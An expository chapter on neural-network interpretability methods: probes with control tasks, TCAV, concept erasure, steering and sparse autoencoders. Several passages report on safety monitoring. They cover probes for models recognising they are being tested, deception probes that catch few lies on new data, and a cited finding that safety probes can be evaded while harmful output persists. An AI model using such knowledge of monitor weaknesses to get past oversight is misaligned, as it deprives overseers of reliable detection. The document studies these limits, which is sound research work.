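A probe is itself a trained model, so it might learn to infer the concept from other information in the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. High accuracy would then reflect the probe's ability rather than how the network represents the concept.

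Their remedy is to give the probe a second task, called a control task, that the network can't have learned. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. For the control task, they drew a random label for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever that word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can succeed on the control task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

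| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear and nonlinear probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorize random labels almost perfectly. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduces its accuracy and makes it much more selective. Dropout, the usual way to regularize such probes, didn't reliably help.

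Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one seems to encode a concept better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorizes.

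Critics agree that probes need a baseline but dispute the choice of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a real word such as "love" can be more than one part of speech, while the control task always gives a word the same label. The best solution to the control task is therefore pure memorization, which makes it a poor imitation of a language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where control tasks ranked a probing method as the least selective, while the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure penalizes probes that need a lot of data or a complicated rule, and the paper finds that it doesn't require the same tuning of the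 probe's settings.

Barez and colleagues explain that when a probe has low selectivity, we can't tell whether it found the concept or exploited something else. Low selectivity is therefore not evidence that the concept is absent.

Researchers still use control tasks, now adapted to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The control shuffles the success labels among states from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

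### Linear or nonlinear

The case for nonlinear probes is that a network may not store a concept along a straight direction. Suppose a layer simply passes on the two smoke readings, and the concept is "exactly one detector is on". It is true at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and false at (0, 0) and (1, 1). No straight line separates the two pairs, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four right. A nonlinear probe gets all four by computing

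ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

which is 1 if exactly one detector is on and 0 otherwise. But the layer only copied its inputs, so the probe did all the work of comparing them. The example counts against both types of probe: the linear one misses information that is there, and the nonlinear one gives the network credit for a concept it never computed.

Hewitt and Liang's second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, shows the same trade-off in real data. Their simplest probe scored 89.0% and a nonlinear one 92.3%. But the nonlinear probe scored 93.0% on the matching control task, so it learned random rules better than it learned grammar. Its extra 3.3 points on the real task may reflect structure that the simplest probe could not detect, or just a greater capacity to memorize.

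Many concepts can be read linearly from a language model's activations. Nguyen and colleagues cite sentiment, refusal and truthfulness, among others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* distinguishes this from the stronger claim that every concept is represented linearly, to which researchers have found counterexamples in some models. A successful linear probe is therefore fairly good evidence that the information is easy to read, but the information may still be present in another form if the probe fails.

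### Probes on new data

Control tasks can reveal that a probe has memorized, but not that it detects the wrong property. Suppose both smoke detectors hang in the same room, so the training data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1). A probe on the small network's ReLU unit will predict "x₁ is on" with 100% accuracy. It will be wrong on a new input of (0, 1), because it detects whether there is any smoke.

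Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found a similar failure in probes for test awareness. Researchers usually take their "test" examples from benchmarks and their "real use" examples from chat logs, but benchmark questions have a distinctive layout, such as four lettered options. Devbunova trained one probe on this contrast, using prompts of matched length. The training data for a second probe also included chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions, and casual dialogue from a test dataset. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

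| Prompts | Correct answer | Standard probe | Probe with varied formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual dialogue from a test dataset | test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark questions | real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe is nearly perfect on the two types of prompt it was trained on but nearly always wrong on the other two. Rewriting chat messages in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe responds to layout rather than formal language.

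Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because that probe was trained on examples of all four types and could have learned to identify their sources. Both probes misclassified every test prompt from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as "real use".

Nguyen and colleagues' probe gave very different results on other safety tests. It classified 100% of the prompts about insider trading as tests, along with 94% of those about deliberate underperformance, 81% of those about role-playing and 37% of those from a dataset about lying. They conclude that the model represents many safety tests as artificial. Their probe was trained on a different model and different prompts, so Devbunova's experiment doesn't refute this conclusion. But they also noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure or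 formatting, and that real users' maths questions could be classified as tests, so layout may explain part of their result too.

The problem extends to comparisons between models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) builds its probes from one of Nguyen and colleagues' sets of prompts and scores them on the same public dataset. It reports that test awareness rises steadily with model size, but larger models might also represent layout more clearly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses more carefully designed training data, with 16 pairs of prompts that each present one task as a test and as ordinary use, matched in topic, style and length. This makes layout a less likely explanation. However, some of the test versions explicitly mention a benchmark, so the probe might detect mentions of testing and miss a test that isn't labelled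 as one.

Deception probes face the same difficulty, and their mistakes could do more harm. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates five of them on data unlike their training data. Their AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.72, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. When at most 1% of honest responses could be wrongly flagged, the probes caught only 1.8% to 7.5% of the deceptive ones. At that limit, in a batch of 10,000 honest responses and 100 deceptive ones, even the best probe would raise about 100 false alarms and catch seven or eight deceptions.

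A probe that works on ordinary new prompts may still fail against someone who is trying to get past it. Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments by Bailey and colleagues in which safety probes failed to flag a model's activations, even though the model still produced the same harmful output.

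## Testing whether a model uses a concept

A probe can detect a concept in a layer even if the concept doesn't affect the network's output. Suppose one layer of a fire alarm's network passes on the two smoke readings and the room temperature, but the output depends only on the smoke. A probe on that layer could detect perfectly whether the room is hot. To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers can calculate how the output responds to a small step in the concept's direction, or change the activation and run the rest of the network.

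### The TCAV score

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) is the best-known method based on small steps. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe the following procedure, shown here for stripes and an image classifier's "zebra" logit z:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Train a linear probe to separate the two sets by their activations h at one layer. The vector at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector (CAV), v.
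3. For each zebra photograph x, calculate how fast the logit rises along v. This is the directional derivative S(x) = ∇z(h(x))·v, where the gradient is taken with respect to the activation.
4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. This share is the TCAV score.

Suppose the layer has two neurons, the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), and there are five zebra photographs.

| Gradient of the logit | Derivative along the CAV |
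|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.2 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.6 |
| (1, −2) | −1.0 |

Three of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. But the derivatives average 0, because the two negative ones are larger in magnitude. The score depends only on the derivatives' signs, so it can suggest that stripes favour "zebra" even when a small step towards stripes leaves the average logit unchanged.

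Any two sets of photographs produce a CAV, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random sets, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a meaningless direction. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test. A concept can pass the test even if its effect is very small. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is more than four standard errors from 0.5. A CAV that consistently captures the wrong concept can also pass.

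### Zebras, captions and eye disease

Many of the first results on GoogLeNet and Inception v3 were expected, such as red being important for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Others suggested bias. For example, the concept "female", which was not one of the network's labels, was highly relevant to the class "apron".

Such results are hard to check, so Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which they could estimate the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with captions written in the images, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions showed how much it relied on the picture. All four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption for taxis, but for cucumbers the balance depended on how often the captions had been wrong. TCAV scores closely followed both patterns.

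Fifty people then tried to answer the same question using Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps for two of the networks. They identified the more important of the two concepts only 52% of the time, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The comparison favours TCAV somewhat, because the researchers supplied the two concepts for it to test.

They also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, one type of aneurysm scored fairly high, although doctors associate it with a higher grade. The model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the unexpected score suggested a plausible cause.

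### Other examples, other layers, other runs

A CAV depends on which examples the researcher contrasts with the concept. Some researchers compute it by subtracting the average of the non-concept examples from the average of the concept examples, the same shortcut they use for probes. If the concept examples average (1, 1) and the non-concept examples average (0, 1), the CAV is (1, 0). With a different set of non-concept examples that averages (1, 0), the CAV is (0, 1). For an input with gradient (1, −1), the derivative along the CAV changes from +1 to −1, although the network and the concept examples are the same.

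Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that several ways of computing CAVs share this dependence, and describe the choice of non-concept examples as rather arbitrary. People can also exploit such weaknesses to produce misleading scores. The choice of concept examples matters too. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, cite evidence that two datasets for the same concept can produce CAVs with little similarity.

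Scores also vary between layers. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) computed TCAV scores for zebras in three image classifiers. The table gives the average across layers, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Concept | GoogLeNet | ResNet50V2 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.78 (0.19) | 0.59 (0.07) | 0.60 (0.15) |
| Zigzagged | 0.65 (0.23) | 0.58 (0.05) | 0.62 (0.10) |
| Dotted | 0.46 (0.22) | 0.47 (0.06) | 0.48 (0.13) |

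In one GoogLeNet layer, all the concepts scored high, including "dotted". Someone who tested only that layer could conclude that dots help the network recognise zebras.

In the small network f = min(1, x₁ + 2·x₂), the TCAV score for the concept "x₁ is on" changes from 0 to 1 between layers when it is computed on the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 1). At the input layer, the CAV is (1, 0), but the output is saturated for both inputs, so both gradients are (0, 0). TCAV counts a derivative of zero as not positive, so the score is 0, which normally means that the concept counts against the answer. At the ReLU unit, the CAV is −1 because the unit's activation is lower on average when x₁ is on. The slope of f with respect to the unit is also −1, so the derivative along the CAV is +1 for both inputs and the score is 1.

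He and colleagues propose merging the CAVs from all layers into one. For "dotted" in GoogLeNet, this cut the standard deviation of its scores between layers from 0.218 to 0.019. However, they trained the merging step to reduce this variation, so the steadier scores aren't necessarily more accurate, since a concept's influence may differ between layers. In MobileNetV2, "zigzagged" still scored slightly above "striped" after merging.

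Correlated concepts cause a different problem. At the small network's ReLU unit, the CAVs for "x₁ is on", "x₂ is on" and "at least one detector is on" are all −1, so all three concepts score 1, although the unit encodes only the third. In image networks, the CAVs for brown and black hair also overlap. Kim and colleagues address this by training the probe on one concept against related ones, such as stripes against dots and mesh, instead of random images. The score then shows which of the related concepts matters more, but not whether any of them matters much.

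Even with the same layer and concept, a new random sample can change the score from 0.7 to 0.5. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. In most of their experiments on images, tables and text, however, the variance of the TCAV score levelled off because some inputs had a true derivative close to zero. More examples bring the estimated derivative for such an input closer to zero, but the estimate can still be positive or negative, so whether the input counts toward the score remains random.

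Averaging the scores from s independent runs divides the variance by s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several runs with modest samples for a stable score, and one large sample for a stable CAV.

### What α-TCAV changes

In May 2026, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replaced the yes-or-no votes with graded ones. For a class with m inputs, their score is

(1/m) · Σᵢ Φ(κ·Sᵢ/τᵢ)

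Here Sᵢ is the derivative for input i, and τᵢ is its standard deviation over repeated draws of the examples for the CAV. The function Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, and κ sets how sharply each vote changes when Sᵢ is near zero. With κ = 1, each vote estimates the probability that the true derivative is positive. A very large κ gives ordinary TCAV.

If τᵢ is 0.5 for all five zebra photographs in the earlier example, the votes with κ = 1 are 0.88, 0.95, 0.66, 0.12 and 0.02. The photograph with a derivative of 0.2 now counts as 0.66 instead of 1, and the overall score falls from 0.6 to 0.52.

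The method needs only one CAV, trained on all the available examples. This contradicts the advice to split the examples between runs. Splitting them gives each run a smaller sample, which makes the CAVs noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), α-TCAV has the same expected score as the average of s ordinary runs. Schnoor and colleagues calculate that its variance is about a third lower than that of the average, assuming that the errors in the derivatives follow a normal distribution.

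Tests of the method on bird photographs used ten attributes, ten classes and between 40 and 400 examples. The version that matches five averaged runs had the lowest variance of the methods compared. The order of the concepts hardly changed, so the main benefit is steadier scores rather than different conclusions.

Graded votes don't help if the CAV points in the wrong direction. Some attributes are much more common in some bird species than in others, so an attribute's CAV may partly separate species. As a check, Schnoor and colleagues computed another direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species. For some graded scores, the error measured against this direction grew slightly as they added examples, because the extra data gave a more precise estimate of the original, confounded direction.

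### Erasing a concept

TCAV predicts the effect of a tiny step, so it can miss what happens when the activation changes substantially. A direct test makes the change and measures the result. For a direction v of length 1, the two basic interventions are

erasing: h′ = h − (h·v)·v

steering: h′ = h + α·v

With h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the component of h along v is 2, so erasing that component leaves (0.8, −0.6). Steering instead adds αv to h, for a chosen α. The network may have needed the concept if erasure changes the output. If steering produces the expected output, adding the direction was enough to cause it.

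Erasing one direction usually doesn't remove a concept completely, because a new probe can often find it in another. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained a probe, erased the directions it used, and repeated this until new probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. They applied the method to BERT's final activations and measured how well BERT then predicted words. Its accuracy before erasure was about 94%, which was high because the words were visible in the input.

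| Erased property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word prediction after | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic parts of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
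| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing, but erasing the boundary information didn't make word prediction worse. When the researchers hid the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasure lowered accuracy by only about one point. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last.

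Erasing basic parts of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of erasure. That comparison covers only six properties, so the individual cases are more convincing than the correlation.

### When erasure removes too much

The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret. The procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 random directions was nearly as harmful. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the correct grammatical labels and retrained its output layer. Word prediction accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so erasure had also destroyed other information. For the other five properties, accuracy recovered to at least 92.7%.

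*LEACE* (2023) shows how to remove much less from the activations. It proves that a linear classifier trained on activations can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. A linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score at the class's average activation. If the average activations are the same, the average scores are too, and variation around them can only add to the classifier's expected loss.

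To erase a concept, it is therefore enough to make the averages equal. The averages of k classes differ in at most k − 1 independent directions, so 41 grammatical labels require the removal of at most 40 directions instead of 738. The LEACE formula does this with the smallest average squared change:

h′ = h − W⁺·P·W·(h − average)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part correlated with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

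*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the repeated-probe method with two methods that equalise the averages, LEACE and mean projection. In two of three cases, removing random directions harmed the model more than the repeated-probe method did, so the damage from that method was not evidence that the model used the property. This did not happen with either of the newer methods. The model also recovered better with them once it was given the correct labels.

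Even after perfect linear erasure, a nonlinear layer can still compute a concept. Suppose a layer only passes on the two smoke detector readings, and the concept is "exactly one detector is on". The readings average (0.5, 0.5) both when exactly one detector is on and when both or neither are, so LEACE changes nothing and a later nonlinear layer can still compute the concept.

Erasure can also remove a related concept. To erase "x₁ is on" from the small network's single ReLU unit, LEACE has to replace every activation with the average, which is 0.25 over the four on/off inputs. The output is then always 0.75, so the answer is "yes" even without smoke. This change doesn't show that the unit encoded x₁ separately, because the erasure removed all the unit's information about smoke.

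When erasing a concept has no effect, the network may simply have a second copy of the information or recompute it later. *LEACE* therefore proposes erasing the concept at every layer in turn. Barez and colleagues warn that imperfect erasure can leave part of the concept behind or affect other concepts, so a study needs to check for both.

### Directions that predict and directions that act

A direction that is good for detecting a concept can be bad for changing it. Suppose one neuron's activation is the concept plus noise, and a second neuron's activation is the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept affects only the first neuron, so the difference between the average activations with and without the concept points along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also change the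 second neuron.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) derives this relationship for a standard type of linear probe. It also proposes a fairer way to compare steering directions, because a large enough push in any direction will change the output. The method scales the pushes so that each disturbs the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, then measures their effect on the concept. The pushes may still disturb the task itself by different amounts.

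Several experiments in 2026 found probes that relied on information the model barely used. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. The directions that mattered most to the probe and those that mattered most to the model overlapped by only about 12%. Removing directions important to both changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of directions important only to the probe changed 6%, and removing as many random directions changed 1%.

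*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses this to build better probes. It first identifies the directions in a layer that have the largest effect on later computation, then trains probes using only those. These probes steered the model much better than unrestricted ones, especially in early and middle layers, and detected concepts almost as well. But they often steered no better than a simple difference of averages. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes trained without a penalty on large weights favour features that do not behave as expected under intervention.

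Steering can also fail because the researcher has the wrong direction. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), pushing activations along a direction from a grammar probe changed no answers at any strength tested. Replacing a whole activation with one from another sentence, known as activation patching, did have an effect, concentrated in certain layers. The model was therefore using something in those activations that the probe's direction did not capture. Patching gives less specific evidence about a concept because it also copies everything else in the activation.

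Some decoded directions have the opposite effect from the one researchers suspect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a 160-million-parameter language model at a stage of training when it did worse than chance on a task with repeated names. A direction in its activations showed whether a name had appeared before, and the direction seemed a likely cause of the errors. But removing it lowered accuracy from 0.317 to 0.290, and subtracting four times as much lowered accuracy to 0.230.

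In other cases, a decoded direction does control the output. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) added a direction associated with a language and reliably changed the language in which several models wrote. Removing the direction sometimes had a strong effect too, but never fully erased the language, so the direction is only part of how the models represent language. The most effective layer varied with the model and the pair of languages.

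Results for one model may not carry over to another. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests whether four models represent which category a word belongs to. All four encoded category membership in a linearly readable form. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the directions encoding it also influenced word predictions fairly strongly, but in Qwen3 14B they often had little influence.

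A model may even encode the right answer but give the wrong one. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses pairs of questions, one asking whether A causes B and the other whether B causes A. It compares what a probe reads from the activations with the model's yes-or-no answer, and concludes that models can encode the direction of causation without expressing it in their answers.

Researchers can also change a concept in the input, so they do not need to find a direction for it. Bjøru and colleagues do this for classifiers of celebrity portraits. When a concept is absent and the classifier does not give a particular answer, they calculate the probability that adding the concept would produce that answer. This measures the concept's effect on the whole model rather than on one layer. The method requires a causal model of how the concepts affect each other and a reliable way to turn a changed set of concepts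 into a new portrait. Errors in either can produce a wrong explanation.

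## Extracting concepts without labels

Probes and TCAV can test only the concepts a researcher has thought of. If an image classifier recognises zebras by the dry grass around them, a test for stripes won't reveal that. Extraction methods instead search the activations for patterns that recur across many inputs, and a person or a language model then names them.

### Clusters, factors and sparse codes

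ACE, which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, extends TCAV as follows:

1. Cut photographs of one class into segments of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Run each segment through the network as a separate image and record its activation.
3. Cluster the activations. Each cluster, such as patches of striped hide, is a candidate concept that TCAV can score.

Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) object to ACE's first two steps in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*. The segmentation ignores what the network has learned, so ACE explains regions of the image rather than the network's own concepts. Cropped segments are also off-distribution for a network trained on whole photographs.

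Clustering has a further limit. It puts each segment in exactly one group, although a patch can be both striped and brown. Matrix factorization allows such mixtures. Let each row of a matrix A be the activation for one input. The method looks for two smaller matrices whose product comes close to A:

A ≈ Z·D

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) shows that ACE, the factorization method CRAFT and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) all minimize the same error, ‖A − Z·D‖², and differ only in their constraints. Each row of A is one input's activation, the rows of D are directions in activation space, and each row of Z lists how much of each direction goes into the corresponding activation.

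| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
| ACE | each row of Z has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 |
| CRAFT | no entry of Z or D is negative |
| SAE | a trained encoder computes Z, and each row has only a few nonzero entries |

Suppose three inputs have the activations (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3). CRAFT can use the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the third input contains both concepts. An SAE that allows one active direction per input can add the direction (1, 1), which makes the third input an example of a separate concept. The best grouping into two clusters puts the first two inputs together and the third in its own cluster.

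The CRAFT solution, the SAE solution and the neurons' own axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), all reconstruct the activations exactly, so reconstruction error can't show which set of concepts is right. Rocchi and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of unsupervised extraction.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network trained on the activations of another. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list of numbers z, and its decoder rebuilds h from them:

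z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes activity in z, which pushes most entries to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction. Some variants limit the number of active entries directly. TopK, for example, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z, together with its direction in W_dec, is an SAE feature, which is different from an input feature such as a pixel.

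SAEs usually have many more features than the layer has neurons, because a layer in superposition represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) uses 32 features per dimension, or 73,728 for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Researchers first applied SAEs to small language models, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and had applied them to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet by 2024.

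In the small network, the ReLU unit's activation is the only one to decompose. Among the four on/off inputs, it is nonzero only at (0, 0), so an SAE would find one feature, naturally named "no smoke". It wouldn't find "x₁ is on", even though a probe could partly predict that concept from the same unit.

### Naming a direction and scoring the name

For images, people usually name a direction by looking at the crops that activate it most. Nobody can do this for tens of thousands of SAE features, so language models write most of the names. Korznikov and colleagues used this procedure:

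1. Collect up to 15 text sequences that activate the feature most strongly, and ask GPT-4o-mini for a short description.
2. Take 50 other sequences that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 that don't.
3. Give a second copy of the model only the description, and ask it which sequences activate the feature. The share it gets right is the score, so guessing gives 0.5.

Other scores require more detailed judgements from the model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses "fuzzing", in which the model judges whether marks in the text pick out the right tokens. In simulation, an older method that takes more compute, the model predicts the strength of the activation at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values. A name that fits the strongest examples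 may not fit ordinary ones, so the 2023 paper also scored its names on randomly chosen passages.

The names given to features can still be inaccurate. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that identified Italian places almost perfectly (AUROC 0.989), but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature responded to "mentions of living rooms", but only reliably in English. When the researchers translated the test prompts into French, its AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.64.

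A good score means the name predicts when the feature is active. It doesn't show that the model uses the feature, or that the direction is special, since random directions in BERT also produced clear patterns in the sentences that activated them most.

### How much of the model the concepts keep

Someone who has extracted twenty concepts will want to know whether they cover what the model relies on. Concept completeness measures how well the model's output can be recovered from the concept codes alone. It is a different property from the completeness of attributions. Kůr and colleagues prove that

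completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L · reconstruction error

The completeness error is the error of the best possible predictor that uses only the codes. The fidelity error is the change in output when the model continues from the reconstructed activation, and L is the steepest slope of the rest of the network. In the small network, f is 1 minus the ReLU unit's activation, so L is 1 and a reconstruction that is off by 0.1 shifts the output by 0.1. For a deep network, L can be so large that the bound is of little use.

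Boubekki and Clemmensen measured how much accuracy remains in practice. They clustered a ResNet34's activations separately for each class, with five clusters per class, or ten for birds. They then matched every position in a new image to its nearest cluster and predicted the class whose clusters appeared most often.

| Prediction from | Handwritten digits | STL10 photographs | 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
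| The original network | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| Clusters in the last block of layers | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| Clusters across the last three blocks | 98.5% | 77.9% | 52.8% |

Clusters from the last block keep nearly all the accuracy. Including earlier blocks gives more detailed maps of the image but loses a third of the accuracy on birds. The researchers used class labels to build the clusters, which helped preserve accuracy. Concepts can also be complete without being understandable to people. A layer's original neurons, for example, are perfectly complete because together they make up the activation.

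To test an SAE in a language model, researchers usually replace the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much the model's loss on text prediction increases. They compare this with the increase from replacing the activation with zeros.

Attribution methods can also score concept codes. Kůr and colleagues show that if everything after the codes is linear, occlusion and gradient × input give identical scores, each equal to the code times its weight. These scores and the constant term add up to the reconstructed output, which may differ from the network's actual output.

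Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (*Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, 2026) use occlusion of this kind to explain why a model rates two photographs as similar. They subtract one SAE feature at a time from each image's activation and record how far the similarity falls. Removing a concept this way is less unnatural than covering pixels. On a measure of how off-distribution the result was for the image model DINOv2, subtraction scored 0.65, while covering or blurring part of a collage scored 1.06 to 1.71. The collages contained only one fixed picture per concept, which made the concepts unusually easy to separate.

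### Random networks and random directions

Heap and colleagues tested SAEs by randomizing the model's weights, as researchers had done with saliency maps in 2018. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model then named 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model, the names scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones. In a control where every token received a new random embedding each time it appeared, scores were near chance.

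A high average naming score is therefore no evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. However, features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained networks the features of later layers covered a wider range of tokens. A possible explanation for the high scores in random networks is that text already consists of sparse, recurring items and a random network passes this structure on, so the names may accurately describe the features even though the network does very little.

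Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space. When all directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

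They also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts held at or near random values. The editing test in the table changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same.

| Version | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
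| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, so current metrics can't be used to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The match is close mainly for the version whose directions could move. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that point, which leaves a great deal of room to learn in thousands of dimensions. The fully fixed versions did clearly worse on both measures in the table, though fixed random directions equalled the trained SAE, at 0.70, on a test of how well a single feature predicts a concept. With tens of thousands of features, some will fit a concept by chance.

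### Different seeds, different features

If SAEs recovered a model's true concepts, two training runs should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights between runs. They paired the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

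By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each for one layer of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. A single SAE therefore misses concepts that another would find. SAEs trained with the older penalty on Σz shared more of their features than TopK SAEs did.

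Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, followed individual features across 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure is higher partly because the study used smaller SAEs and compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none.

The unstable features mattered little individually. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far less than removing the stable ones. The descriptions of unstable features were also more superficial, as 38.9% mentioned a substring, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

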